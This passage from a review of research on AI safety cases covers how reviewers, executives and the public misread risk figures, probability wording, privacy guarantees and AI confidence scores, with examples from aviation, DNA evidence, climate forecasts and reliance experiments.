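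Lorenz and Fritz (*Scalable Delphi*, 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. They took published results showing how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it. The estimates correlated with the true results at 0.87 to 0.95. On one of the three benchmarks, using only the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. Estimates generally improved as the panel received more relevant information. In one comparison, the model panel differed from a human panel by 5 percentage points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

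These results are encouraging for quantities similar to the hidden ones. But even with a high correlation, every estimate could be 20 points too high, which would matter a great deal when many estimates are multiplied together. More importantly, a safety case needs figures that nobody can look up, such as the chance that a real attack on a hospital succeeds. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this, and say that a good estimator must pass their tests but that passing doesn't prove its estimates are right. Newer models may well do better on such tests, but the unobservable quantities will remain hard to check.

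### How well do people review the argument itself?

If a score is only worth calculating for a sound argument, a lot depends on the people who judge soundness. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues report that two of them looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. The cases covered flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing European airspace as a whole.

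| Safety case | Flagged by reviewer A | Flagged by reviewer B | Flagged by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only eight of the 45 faults on the final lists were flagged by both reviewers. They disagreed less than this suggests, because one inference recurred throughout the first case and reviewer A stopped marking it after a few instances. But each reviewer also found two examples of misleading language in that case, and all four were different. Reviewer A, who had more training in logic, found a wider variety of faults.

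The faults were often simple. One argument had four reasons why the design of a training programme for flight crews was valid. Three of them were only that someone had specified parts of the programme, which doesn't show that the programme is any good. Both reviewers noticed that the whole-airspace argument went from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole without covering what happens when controllers hand an aircraft from one region to the next.

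The study was small, and the researchers aimed to list all the faults rather than measure agreement. Two of the safety cases were preliminary, and faulty reasoning doesn't show that the airspace was unsafe. The study still gives an overseer a good reason to ask for more than one reviewer and to ask what each found before they discussed the case.

Another option is to have a machine check the argument. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* examined 20 papers that proposed writing all or part of safety or security arguments formally, and found that none supported its claims of benefit with substantial evidence. A program can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but most safety arguments contain a step like "we searched properly for hazards, so we have found them all". An author can make this step logically valid by changing the premise to "we have found all the hazards", but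 someone still has to judge whether that premise is true, which is just as hard. Formal notation also means that fewer people can read the argument, and the MIT experiments on specifications suggest that even those who can read it will miss things.

### Does confirmation bias explain weak reviews?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret new evidence as supporting it. Writing a safety case seems to encourage this bias, because the writers set out to show that the system is safe.

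The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's manufacturer had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review of 2009, found it full of errors and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and found that producing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

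Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for risks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases for advanced AI could also become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision. Many of these cases argue that a finished system is safe to release because tests revealed no problem. In older safety-critical industries, a safety case also has to explain how the designers reduced each danger during development. Feakins and colleagues consider the AI testing rigorous and don't accuse developers of wanting a rubber stamp.

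Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident without giving them the knowledge to justify it. The NASA review's question about engineers' competence is an example, since a record of incompetence would have earned the same mark as a record of excellence. An overseer can check for this by asking, for each test or review, which result would have stopped the release. If nobody can name one, the activity shouldn't raise the score.

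The Nimrod disaster shows that a shared belief in safety can ruin a safety case, but one disaster can't show how often this happens. Few experiments have studied safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) sets up an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the structure of the argument they produce. This concerns how people write safety cases, and a reviewer could still miss a flaw in a well-structured one. In one scoring technique from the NASA review, assessors rate the evidence both for and against each claim, which is meant to reduce confirmation bias. Its developers report good early experience but no experiment.

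The closest recent evidence is *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025). Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested more than half of the people who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for one European government. The 56 analysts and 116 master's students who completed the study answered puzzles about how to test a hypothesis, had about 40 minutes of training, and then answered a second set of puzzles. The training consisted of a lecture on biases and a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

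Analysts showed less confirmation bias than students, even on puzzles unrelated to risk, and both groups improved after the training. But there was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The second test came right after the training, and nobody reviewed a safety case. The analysts' average bias score stayed above 0.35 in every test, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a biased answer every time. Both groups believed they were less biased than other people, but this belief was unrelated to how biased their answers were, so asking reviewers whether they can be impartial is unlikely to help.

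Some evidence points against confirmation bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) cited a study that he said established that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. The second MIT experiment on specifications also found no clear tendency to approve faulty rules. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers were looking for faults, yet each missed many that the other found. Inattention or a lack of training in logic could explain these misses better than a wish to find the system safe.

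These findings are compatible if the bias mainly affects which evidence people gather and which dangers they think of, and has less effect on whether they notice a bad inference in a written argument. The Nimrod case fits this explanation, but no experiment here tests it. If the explanation is right, telling reviewers to be sceptical will help less than bringing in people who would look for different evidence.

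Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers argue for safety as strongly as they can, while challengers from inside and outside the company try to defeat the argument. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution roughly cancel out. The comparison is optimistic for AI, because outside challengers usually know far less about the system than its developers do. The supporting evidence is mostly anecdotal. For instance, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident, and someone involved partly credited their different mindset.

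### What an executive would see

The person who approves a release may have time to read only one page. Barrett and colleagues propose a diagram that rates four things separately: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, agreement among experts with different interests, and the calculated confidence. A short text would explain the diagram, and an evaluator could add a signed statement saying why the argument seems sound, which doubts they explored and what evidence would prove them wrong.

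Separate ratings improve on a single score because they keep strong evidence from hiding a weak argument. In the researchers' example, though, the calculated confidence is low, and they expect this to be common for realistic cyber misuse cases. An executive might conclude that the system is dangerous, even though the number may be low mainly because the argument has many parts. Another might see three good ratings and learn to ignore the fourth.

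Barrett and colleagues recommend randomised trials with the intended audience, run by people who didn't design the display. They describe no trial of their own, so we don't know whether executives would understand the diagram or make better decisions with it. A trial should include a version that lists the unresolved defeaters in plain words. For the toy adviser, an executive could learn what to fix by reading "the web form accepts 60 years, and the proof stops at 40", but not by seeing a drop from 0.80 to 0.77.

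## How do people misread small risks and confidence figures?

An overseer can misread a risk figure even when the figure is correct. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for decades, mostly with medical tests, court evidence, gambles and climate forecasts. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about data, is the closest thing to a safety proof that researchers have tried to explain to the public. None of the experiments below used a formal assurance for an AI system, so applying their results to safety reports is an inference.

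### Forgetting how common unsafe systems are

Suppose a check passes 99% of safe components and 10% of unsafe ones, and a component has just passed. It is tempting to conclude that the component has a 10% chance of being unsafe, but that figure describes how often unsafe components pass, not how many of the passing components are unsafe. To work out the second figure, one also needs the base rate, which here is the share of components that were unsafe before anyone ran the check. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore that share:

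P(unsafe, given a pass) = (share unsafe × 0.10) / (share unsafe × 0.10 + share safe × 0.99)

If 5% of components are unsafe, this is 0.005 / 0.9455, or about 0.5%. If half are unsafe, it is 0.05 / 0.545, or about 9%. The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 components:

| Out of 1,000 components | If 5% are unsafe | If half are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and pass | about 940 of 950 | 495 of 500 |
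| Unsafe and pass | 5 of 50 | 50 of 500 |
| Unsafe among those that pass | 5 of 945, or 0.5% | 50 of 545, or 9% |

A pass therefore leaves about 17 times as much risk in the second case, even though the check is just as good. An assurance report could describe the check perfectly and still omit the base rate, which may be unknown for a new kind of AI system. The right-hand column is plausible, since nearly half of the AI-written specifications that Ma and colleagues audited were faulty.

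Psychologists call counts like those in the table natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. The benefit is well established, but about three-quarters of people still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many people who went wrong had translated the counts back into probabilities and got lost in the calculation.

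People also struggle with the remaining arithmetic. According to *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, performance drops sharply when a problem needs more than one numerical step, even if each step is simple. In *The Effects of Working Memory and Probability Format on Bayesian Reasoning*, natural frequencies no longer helped significantly when people had to do a demanding memory task at the same time. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, mentions one in which inexperienced business students benefited more from natural frequencies than experienced managers did. A busy executive may therefore gain less from the counts than the meta-analysis suggests. Printing the answer, "about 5 of the 945 components that passed are unsafe", would be safer than leaving readers to calculate it from the counts.

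### DNA evidence and the larger risk of laboratory error

In a DNA case, an expert may testify that only one person in a billion shares the profile found at the crime scene. Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, points out that the jury doesn't have a match, only a laboratory's report of one, and that laboratories sometimes mislabel or contaminate samples. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 times. The chance of a reported match for someone who isn't the source is then roughly

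0.000000001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001

A profile shared by one person in a trillion would barely change this total. Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments works the same way.

Koehler estimated the error rate from tests in which laboratories compared samples of known origin. Across five sets of tests between 1988 and 1994, the rate of wrongly reported matches ranged from one in several hundred to one in several thousand. These figures are too old to apply to today's laboratories, but developers of AI systems could easily make the arguments that laboratories made then. One was that a particular laboratory had never made a mistake. If its true error rate is e, the chance of ten correct results in a row is (1 − e)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when e reaches 26%. Ten perfect results are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The limit falls to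 3% after a hundred perfect results and to 0.3% after a thousand.

Another argument was that the industry's average error rate didn't apply to a laboratory with experienced staff and careful procedures. Koehler replies that almost any laboratory can list such advantages, and not all laboratories can be better than average. A laboratory that claims to be better should have to show it with data.

Researchers disagree about whether jurors take laboratory error into account. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) summarises a 1995 experiment in which the chance of a coincidental match was one in a billion and the laboratory's error rate was 2% or 0.1%. Mock jurors told only the chance of coincidence convicted twice as often as those given the error rate or a combined figure. But Nance and Morris, in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, found that information about comparatively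 large error rates, when it had any effect, made jurors more willing to convict.

Most studies have found that jurors give DNA evidence too little weight. Kaye and colleagues showed a 70-minute videotaped trial to 480 people who had reported for jury duty and had them deliberate in groups of eight. A prosecution expert testified that DNA from hairs ruled out 99.98% of white men. Some jurors committed the "prosecutor's fallacy" by treating that 99.98% as the chance that the hairs came from the defendant. More leaned towards the opposite mistake, which the defence lawyer had encouraged, of thinking the evidence was worthless because dozens of other local men could also match.

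An overseer could make either mistake about the component check, treating the 99% as the chance that a component is safe or dismissing the check as useless because some unsafe components pass. The studies therefore don't support a general warning that people give impressive numbers too much weight. However, *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* found that jurors did give DNA evidence too much weight when the risk of a false report was high compared with the chance of coincidence. A safety proof with a tiny stated risk and a doubtful specification is closer to that case than to the others.

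### The same evidence in three wordings

Koehler gave 256 adults a written summary of a rape case and described the DNA match in one of three ways. Half of the participants saw the number 100 in the description of the match, and half saw 1,000.

| What the expert said about the match | Average judged chance that the defendant was the source | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 person in 100 would have this profile | 65% | 21% |
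| The match is 100 times more likely if he is the source than if he isn't | 75% | 35% |
| Given the match, he is 100 times more likely to be the source than not | 80% | 41% |

The first two statements describe roughly the same evidence, and the difference in verdicts between them was only borderline significant. The third is a much stronger claim that DNA evidence alone can't support, because the claim also depends on everything else known about the suspect. Yet people's responses to the second and third statements did not differ significantly.

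For the component check, the second kind of statement would be "a pass is 9.9 times more likely for a safe component than for an unsafe one". That holds whatever share of components is unsafe. The third kind, "a component that passes is 9.9 times more likely to be safe than unsafe", is true only if half of all components are unsafe. If 5% are unsafe, the correct figure is 188. Overseers might well confuse the two statements, as Koehler's participants seem to have done.

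Changing 100 to 1,000 had no detectable effect on either judgement. If overseers are similarly insensitive, they might not credit a developer who reduced a risk tenfold, or suspect one who overstated a system's safety tenfold.

Evidence also gets weaker as the claim gets broader. In O. J. Simpson's murder trial, the defence alleged that police had planted some of the blood. Koehler calculates that for a juror who put the chance of this at 20%, the blood match could be at most five times more likely if Simpson had been in contact with the crime scene than if he hadn't. The match could still be very strong evidence that the blood was his. Similarly, a proof can be excellent evidence that a program meets its specification but much weaker evidence that the program is safe.

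### Denominators, zeros, first numbers and decimal places

Denominator neglect means paying too much attention to the top number in a ratio and too little to the bottom one. People sometimes judge a risk of 1 in 10 to be smaller than a risk of 10 in 100, although the two are equal. If a report puts one hazard at "3 in 10,000" and another at "1 in 2,000", readers might think the first is more likely, although the second is. Writing the second as "5 in 10,000" would prevent this mistake.

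Counts may also make jurors think of other people who could match. In another of Koehler's experiments with mock jurors, described in Times Higher Education, 56% thought it 99% likely that the DNA was the defendant's when the statistics were percentages about the suspect's chance of matching by coincidence. Only 10% thought so when the statistics were counts that drew attention to other possible matches. The article's match figures differ between the two groups, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

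The certainty effect is the extra weight people give to an outcome that is certain, including a risk of exactly zero. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 experiments, 80% of people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, most people preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. A 2020 replication with 4,098 people in 19 countries reproduced 12 of the 13 main contrasts, though some effects were smaller.

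An overseer who reads "Proved: no violations" may overvalue the proof because it reduces a risk to zero. Suppose she can pay either for a proof that removes a 1% risk of failure in one component or for testing that cuts another component's risk from 10% to 5%. If the two failures are equally harmful, the testing prevents five times as much expected harm, but she may still prefer the proof.

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Anchoring was one of the strongest effects in Many Labs, a 2014 project that repeated well-known experiments with 36 groups of participants. An assessor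 who reads the developer's figure of "1 in 10,000" before making an estimate may therefore stay too close to it. Asking for the assessor's estimate before showing the developer's figure would avoid this, although nobody appears to have tested it with safety cases.

Readers may also treat a precise figure as an accurate one. A developer could report that 0.53% of passing components are unsafe, but the decimals are meaningless if the base rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Legal scholars long worried that the apparent precision of statistics would overwhelm jurors. Kaye and colleagues call this "armchair speculation", and their review found that jurors undervalued statistics more often than they overvalued them. The case for caution about precise figures rests more on the arithmetic than on evidence about how readers behave.

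### What readers understand by "very unlikely"

Some organisations describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its words fixed meanings. According to a news report by Verma, Howgego and Padma, "unlikely" means a chance below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

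Surveys in 24 countries and 17 languages found that the public read the IPCC's probability words as meaning probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Someone who reads that a flood is "very unlikely" may think it more probable than the scientists do. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers' estimates closer to the intended meaning, and this held across countries. Budescu (2016), whose work with colleagues established much of this, recommended that the IPCC always print the range and use categories that match the public's understanding of the words and don't overlap. Under the current definitions, a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

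Even readers who correctly interpret a term like "very unlikely" could misjudge the risk in an AI safety report. If a harmful action is "very unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, its probability could be 9%. That may be tolerable for an event that has one chance to happen, but not for each of the million decisions a system makes in a day. The report would have to state whether the figure is per decision, per year or over the system's lifetime.

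Words with similar numerical meanings can also leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, people took "unlikely" to mean about 24% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, versus 22% for "a small possibility". In another experiment, the range "10–33%" drew attention to the possibility that the event would happen, much as "a small probability" did. The wording did not significantly affect how concerned people were.

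A safety team that writes "loss of control is unlikely" may therefore make readers think experts disagree about it, and lead them to focus on reasons it won't happen. "There is a small probability of loss of control" keeps readers' attention on the danger. The experiments tested how people in the UK read climate forecasts, so both effects could differ for engineers reading about software.

### Differential privacy, a guarantee that depends on one number

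An organisation that uses differential privacy adds random noise to data or published statistics, so that the results are nearly the same whether or not any one person's data is included. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's entry, and any set S of possible results, a method A has to satisfy

P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee, and smaller values protect people better. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) illustrates this with a survey of students about illegal drugs. Each student secretly flips a coin. After heads they answer truthfully, and after tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user answers "yes" three-quarters of the time and a non-user one-quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities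 is 3, and ε is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. If students instead roll a die and let a coin flip decide their answer only when they roll a one, the ratio rises to 11 and ε to about 2.4. The survey becomes more accurate, but a "yes" reveals much more about the student who gave it.

The term "differentially private" can be accurate whether the privacy guarantee is strong or weak. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that the guarantee can range from perfect privacy when ε is 0 to none as ε grows without limit. In Smart, Sood and Vaccaro's study of browsing histories, randomly changing 1% of the answers about 200 websites would give an ε of about 920. That guarantee would be mathematically valid but almost worthless, like a proof of a trivial specification.

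*What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart et al., 2023) tested ways of explaining ε to 963 people. Participants imagined wanting to report in a workplace survey that their manager didn't support them, knowing the manager might retaliate. In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else is satisfied, so the true number of complaints is 0 or 1. The company adds noise to this number before publishing it, and the manager suspects the employee if the published figure is above 0.5. The chance of this is 1 − ½e^(−ε/2) if the employee complains and ½e^(−ε/2) if the employee doesn't take part.

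| ε | Reports out of 100 that raise suspicion if the employee doesn't take part | If the employee complains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some participants read two of these counts, some also saw them as rows of icons, and others saw ten sample reports, five for each choice. On two questions about the risk, the odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as high for people who read the counts as for those who saw the sample reports, and 7.6 times as high for people who also saw the icons. The test favoured the counts, because one question asked whether complaining would more than double the chance of suspicion. People could work that out from the counts but could hardly do so from ten noisy samples, since at an ε of 0.5 a typical error in a published figure is nearly three complaints, while the employee's answer changes the true figure by only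 one.

People who saw the sample reports understood the risk worst, yet they were the most willing to answer the survey. Their odds of agreeing were nearly four times those of people who read a standard explanation without ε. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe this as "nearly four times as likely", which readers could mistake for four times the probability. If half of one group agreed, four times the odds would mean that 80% of the other group agreed. Reassuringly, people became less willing to answer as ε rose and the protection weakened.

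That sensitivity may not carry over to real decisions. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro asked people to share what they believed would be their real browsing history. Explanations of the protection had little effect on willingness to share, and fewer than 25% of people changed their minds after reading them. Many already trusted or distrusted the researchers, or felt they had nothing to hide. Participants also felt they understood the explanations well but did poorly on questions about them. Tausch and colleagues' work on a proven adviser raised this risk but did not test it.

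ε also doesn't fully describe the protection. A company can add noise before it collects people's data, or collect the exact data and add noise only to what it publishes. In the second case, hackers or employees could still see the exact records, even with an excellent ε. In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) showed four people diagrams of this, with a "privacy barrier" and the hackers on the unprotected side. Two of the four still said the barrier would keep hackers out. Lock icons reminded some people of encryption, and one participant objected that data isn't "completely locked" if some of it goes into published reports.

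The same researchers then surveyed 698 people. A table listing who could and couldn't see a person's data showed promise for setting accurate expectations, but a description of how the method worked wasn't enough. Adding a short description to the table increased trust. A safety proof has a similar gap between its mathematical guarantee and the dangers readers have in mind, so a list of what could still go wrong might help there too.

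Professionals also make mistakes. Several of the 15 data users in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) wrongly assumed that differential privacy protected people less because it left the data more useful. That reasoning doesn't hold when comparing two different methods, though the mistake is understandable because a larger ε does make data more useful and less private.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

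Developers might leave out ranges and caveats because they fear losing readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this with news-style texts in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges made people see the figures as less certain but had only a minor effect on trust. People's prior beliefs about contested topics such as immigration affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

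*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two later studies in which people found information less trustworthy when it came with a statement that uncertainty existed, but no numbers, than when it came with a numerical range. Only one of the studies found a decline in trust in the source, so that effect is less clear. The paper advises against replacing a known range with a sentence such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

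These studies measured trust in public statistics. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system may react more strongly to a wide range. If the range is wide because the evidence is weak, some loss of trust would be appropriate. For the component check, following the advice would mean writing "between 0.5% and 9% of passing components are unsafe, depending on how many were unsafe to begin with" instead of "about 0.5%, subject to some uncertainty".

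## Does showing an AI system's confidence lead people to rely on it at the right times?

An AI system can attach a confidence figure to each answer, such as "90% sure" or "55% sure". Ideally, people would accept the confident answers and check the doubtful ones more carefully. Researchers have tested whether they do, mostly with puzzles, photographs and quiz questions. None of the experiments below used a safety proof or certificate.

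In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that advised them on handling ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change as they flew. Those who saw the changing confidence had fewer ice-related stalls and were more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI's confidence in each prediction. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were more likely to follow the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%. This did not make their decisions more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little to correct the AI's mistakes. Like most early work, Zhang's study assumed that the confidence figures matched how often the AI was right,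 but later researchers have tested what happens when they don't.

### Counting two kinds of mistake

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and confidence, and then keeps or changes their first answer. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this kind of step-by-step design.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose an AI reviewer says whether each of 100 components is safe and is right about 70 of them. A person judges every component before and after seeing the AI's verdict:

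| AI's verdict | Person's first verdict | Components | Final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

The person ends up agreeing with 18 of the AI's 30 wrong verdicts, an over-reliance rate of 60%. She rejects 10 of its 70 correct verdicts, an under-reliance rate of 14%.

However, she had already made 10 of those 18 mistakes before she saw the AI's verdict, so the AI didn't cause them. Counting only the components on which she and the AI initially disagreed gives an over-reliance rate of 8 out of 20 and an under-reliance rate of 10 out of 25, or 40% each. Researchers use both ways of counting, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

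Final accuracy was the most common measure in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but it can hide over-reliance. This person gets 72 components right. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking would get 70 right, almost as many, while accepting all 30 of the AI's mistakes.

### People take confidence figures at face value

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify, with help from an AI, which of three American cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants got no feedback on whether any answer was right.

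In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. Both experiments then measured how people did on 30 further photographs without feedback.

| Average stated confidence | Help | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
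| 70% (well calibrated) | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, only 29% of people using the underconfident AI and 26% of those using the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most thought the AI's confidence figures were about right. With help, roughly three-quarters recognised the problem, but their accuracy hardly improved. People who knew their AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice.

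The wording of the warning may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so people who took it literally would have corrected too far. The wording can't explain the result for the underconfident AI, which people should have followed more once they knew it was underconfident. Li and colleagues found that people who learned that the confidence figures were faulty also lost trust in the AI's answers, although the answers were as accurate as before.

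The first experiment also shows why reported trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, even though one group adopted 40% of the AI's advice and another adopted 70%.

A fact-checking experiment with 208 people gives weaker evidence on the same point. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found that reported trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed an AI. They also found that, within each of the three groups, people who reported more trust followed the AI less. These two results are hard to reconcile because the groups barely differed in trust or reliance, so one of the results may be an error.

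In the same experiment, participants chose between using the AI's verdict on a claim and doing more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-certainty ones, yet people used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. But they also used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones, probably because they could open the source documents with one click. Most people opened both documents for every claim.

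Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labelled its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers called a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

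Fregosi and colleagues use an unusual definition of calibration. In the ordinary sense, a well-calibrated system that says "80%" is still wrong one time in five, but they would count those confident mistakes as miscalibrated. Every participant saw both calibrated and miscalibrated labels, on different puzzles, so the experiment doesn't compare a good scoring system with a bad one. It does show that people follow the label, which helps them when it fits the answer and hurts them when it doesn't. Only 8 of the 15 high and low labels fitted, so they were almost useless as a guide.

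Fregosi and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was. That could happen when people give good advice too little weight. Exaggerating confidence is risky for safety scores, however, because a developer who wants approval already has a reason to overstate them.

### Learning from experience to discount a score

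People can correct for a misleading score if they see enough results. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. Participants then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the stated confidence was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the outcome immediately after each of 50 rounds.

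| Confidence signal | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with overconfident or underconfident signals did as well as those with the standard one. But 44% of people with the reversed signal never learned to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

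A reversed safety score, where more dangerous systems score higher, is plausible because leaving assumptions out of a safety case can raise its score. This could happen if careless developers leave out more assumptions.

Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people learn. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the person's estimate of the chance that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

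Here b is baseline trust and w is how strongly the person responds to the stated figure. At c = 50% the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. People started with b at about 0.6, which means they gave an AI that stated 50% confidence a 65% chance of being right. In the overconfident group b fell to −1.9, so by the end they gave the same stated confidence only a 13% chance of being right.

After each round, the model compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

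new b = b + α · (g − v)

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and w changes in a similar way. If someone gives the AI a 90% chance of being right, her trust drops sharply when it is wrong, because g − v is −0.9, but barely changes when it is right, because g − v is only 0.1. In the overconfident group, α for baseline trust was also larger after the AI's mistakes (0.46) than after its successes (0.29), so people learned most about how far to trust it from its confident errors.

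The task was easier than most real ones. The AI's confidence when it was right overlapped very little with its confidence when it was wrong, so a perfect judge could have reached 97%.

### Longer explanations and confidence

Language models usually explain their answers instead of giving a numerical confidence level. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

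The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

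In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the AI's explanations. For each question, participants saw either a single sentence, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", or a similar sentence followed by a short or long explanation. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). A 40-page safety report could have the same effect on an executive, though the experiment didn't test that.

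People's estimates became more accurate when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when "I am not sure" appeared with low-confidence answers. Their own answers did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The researchers found this by selecting the matching cases from their data afterwards, so no participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

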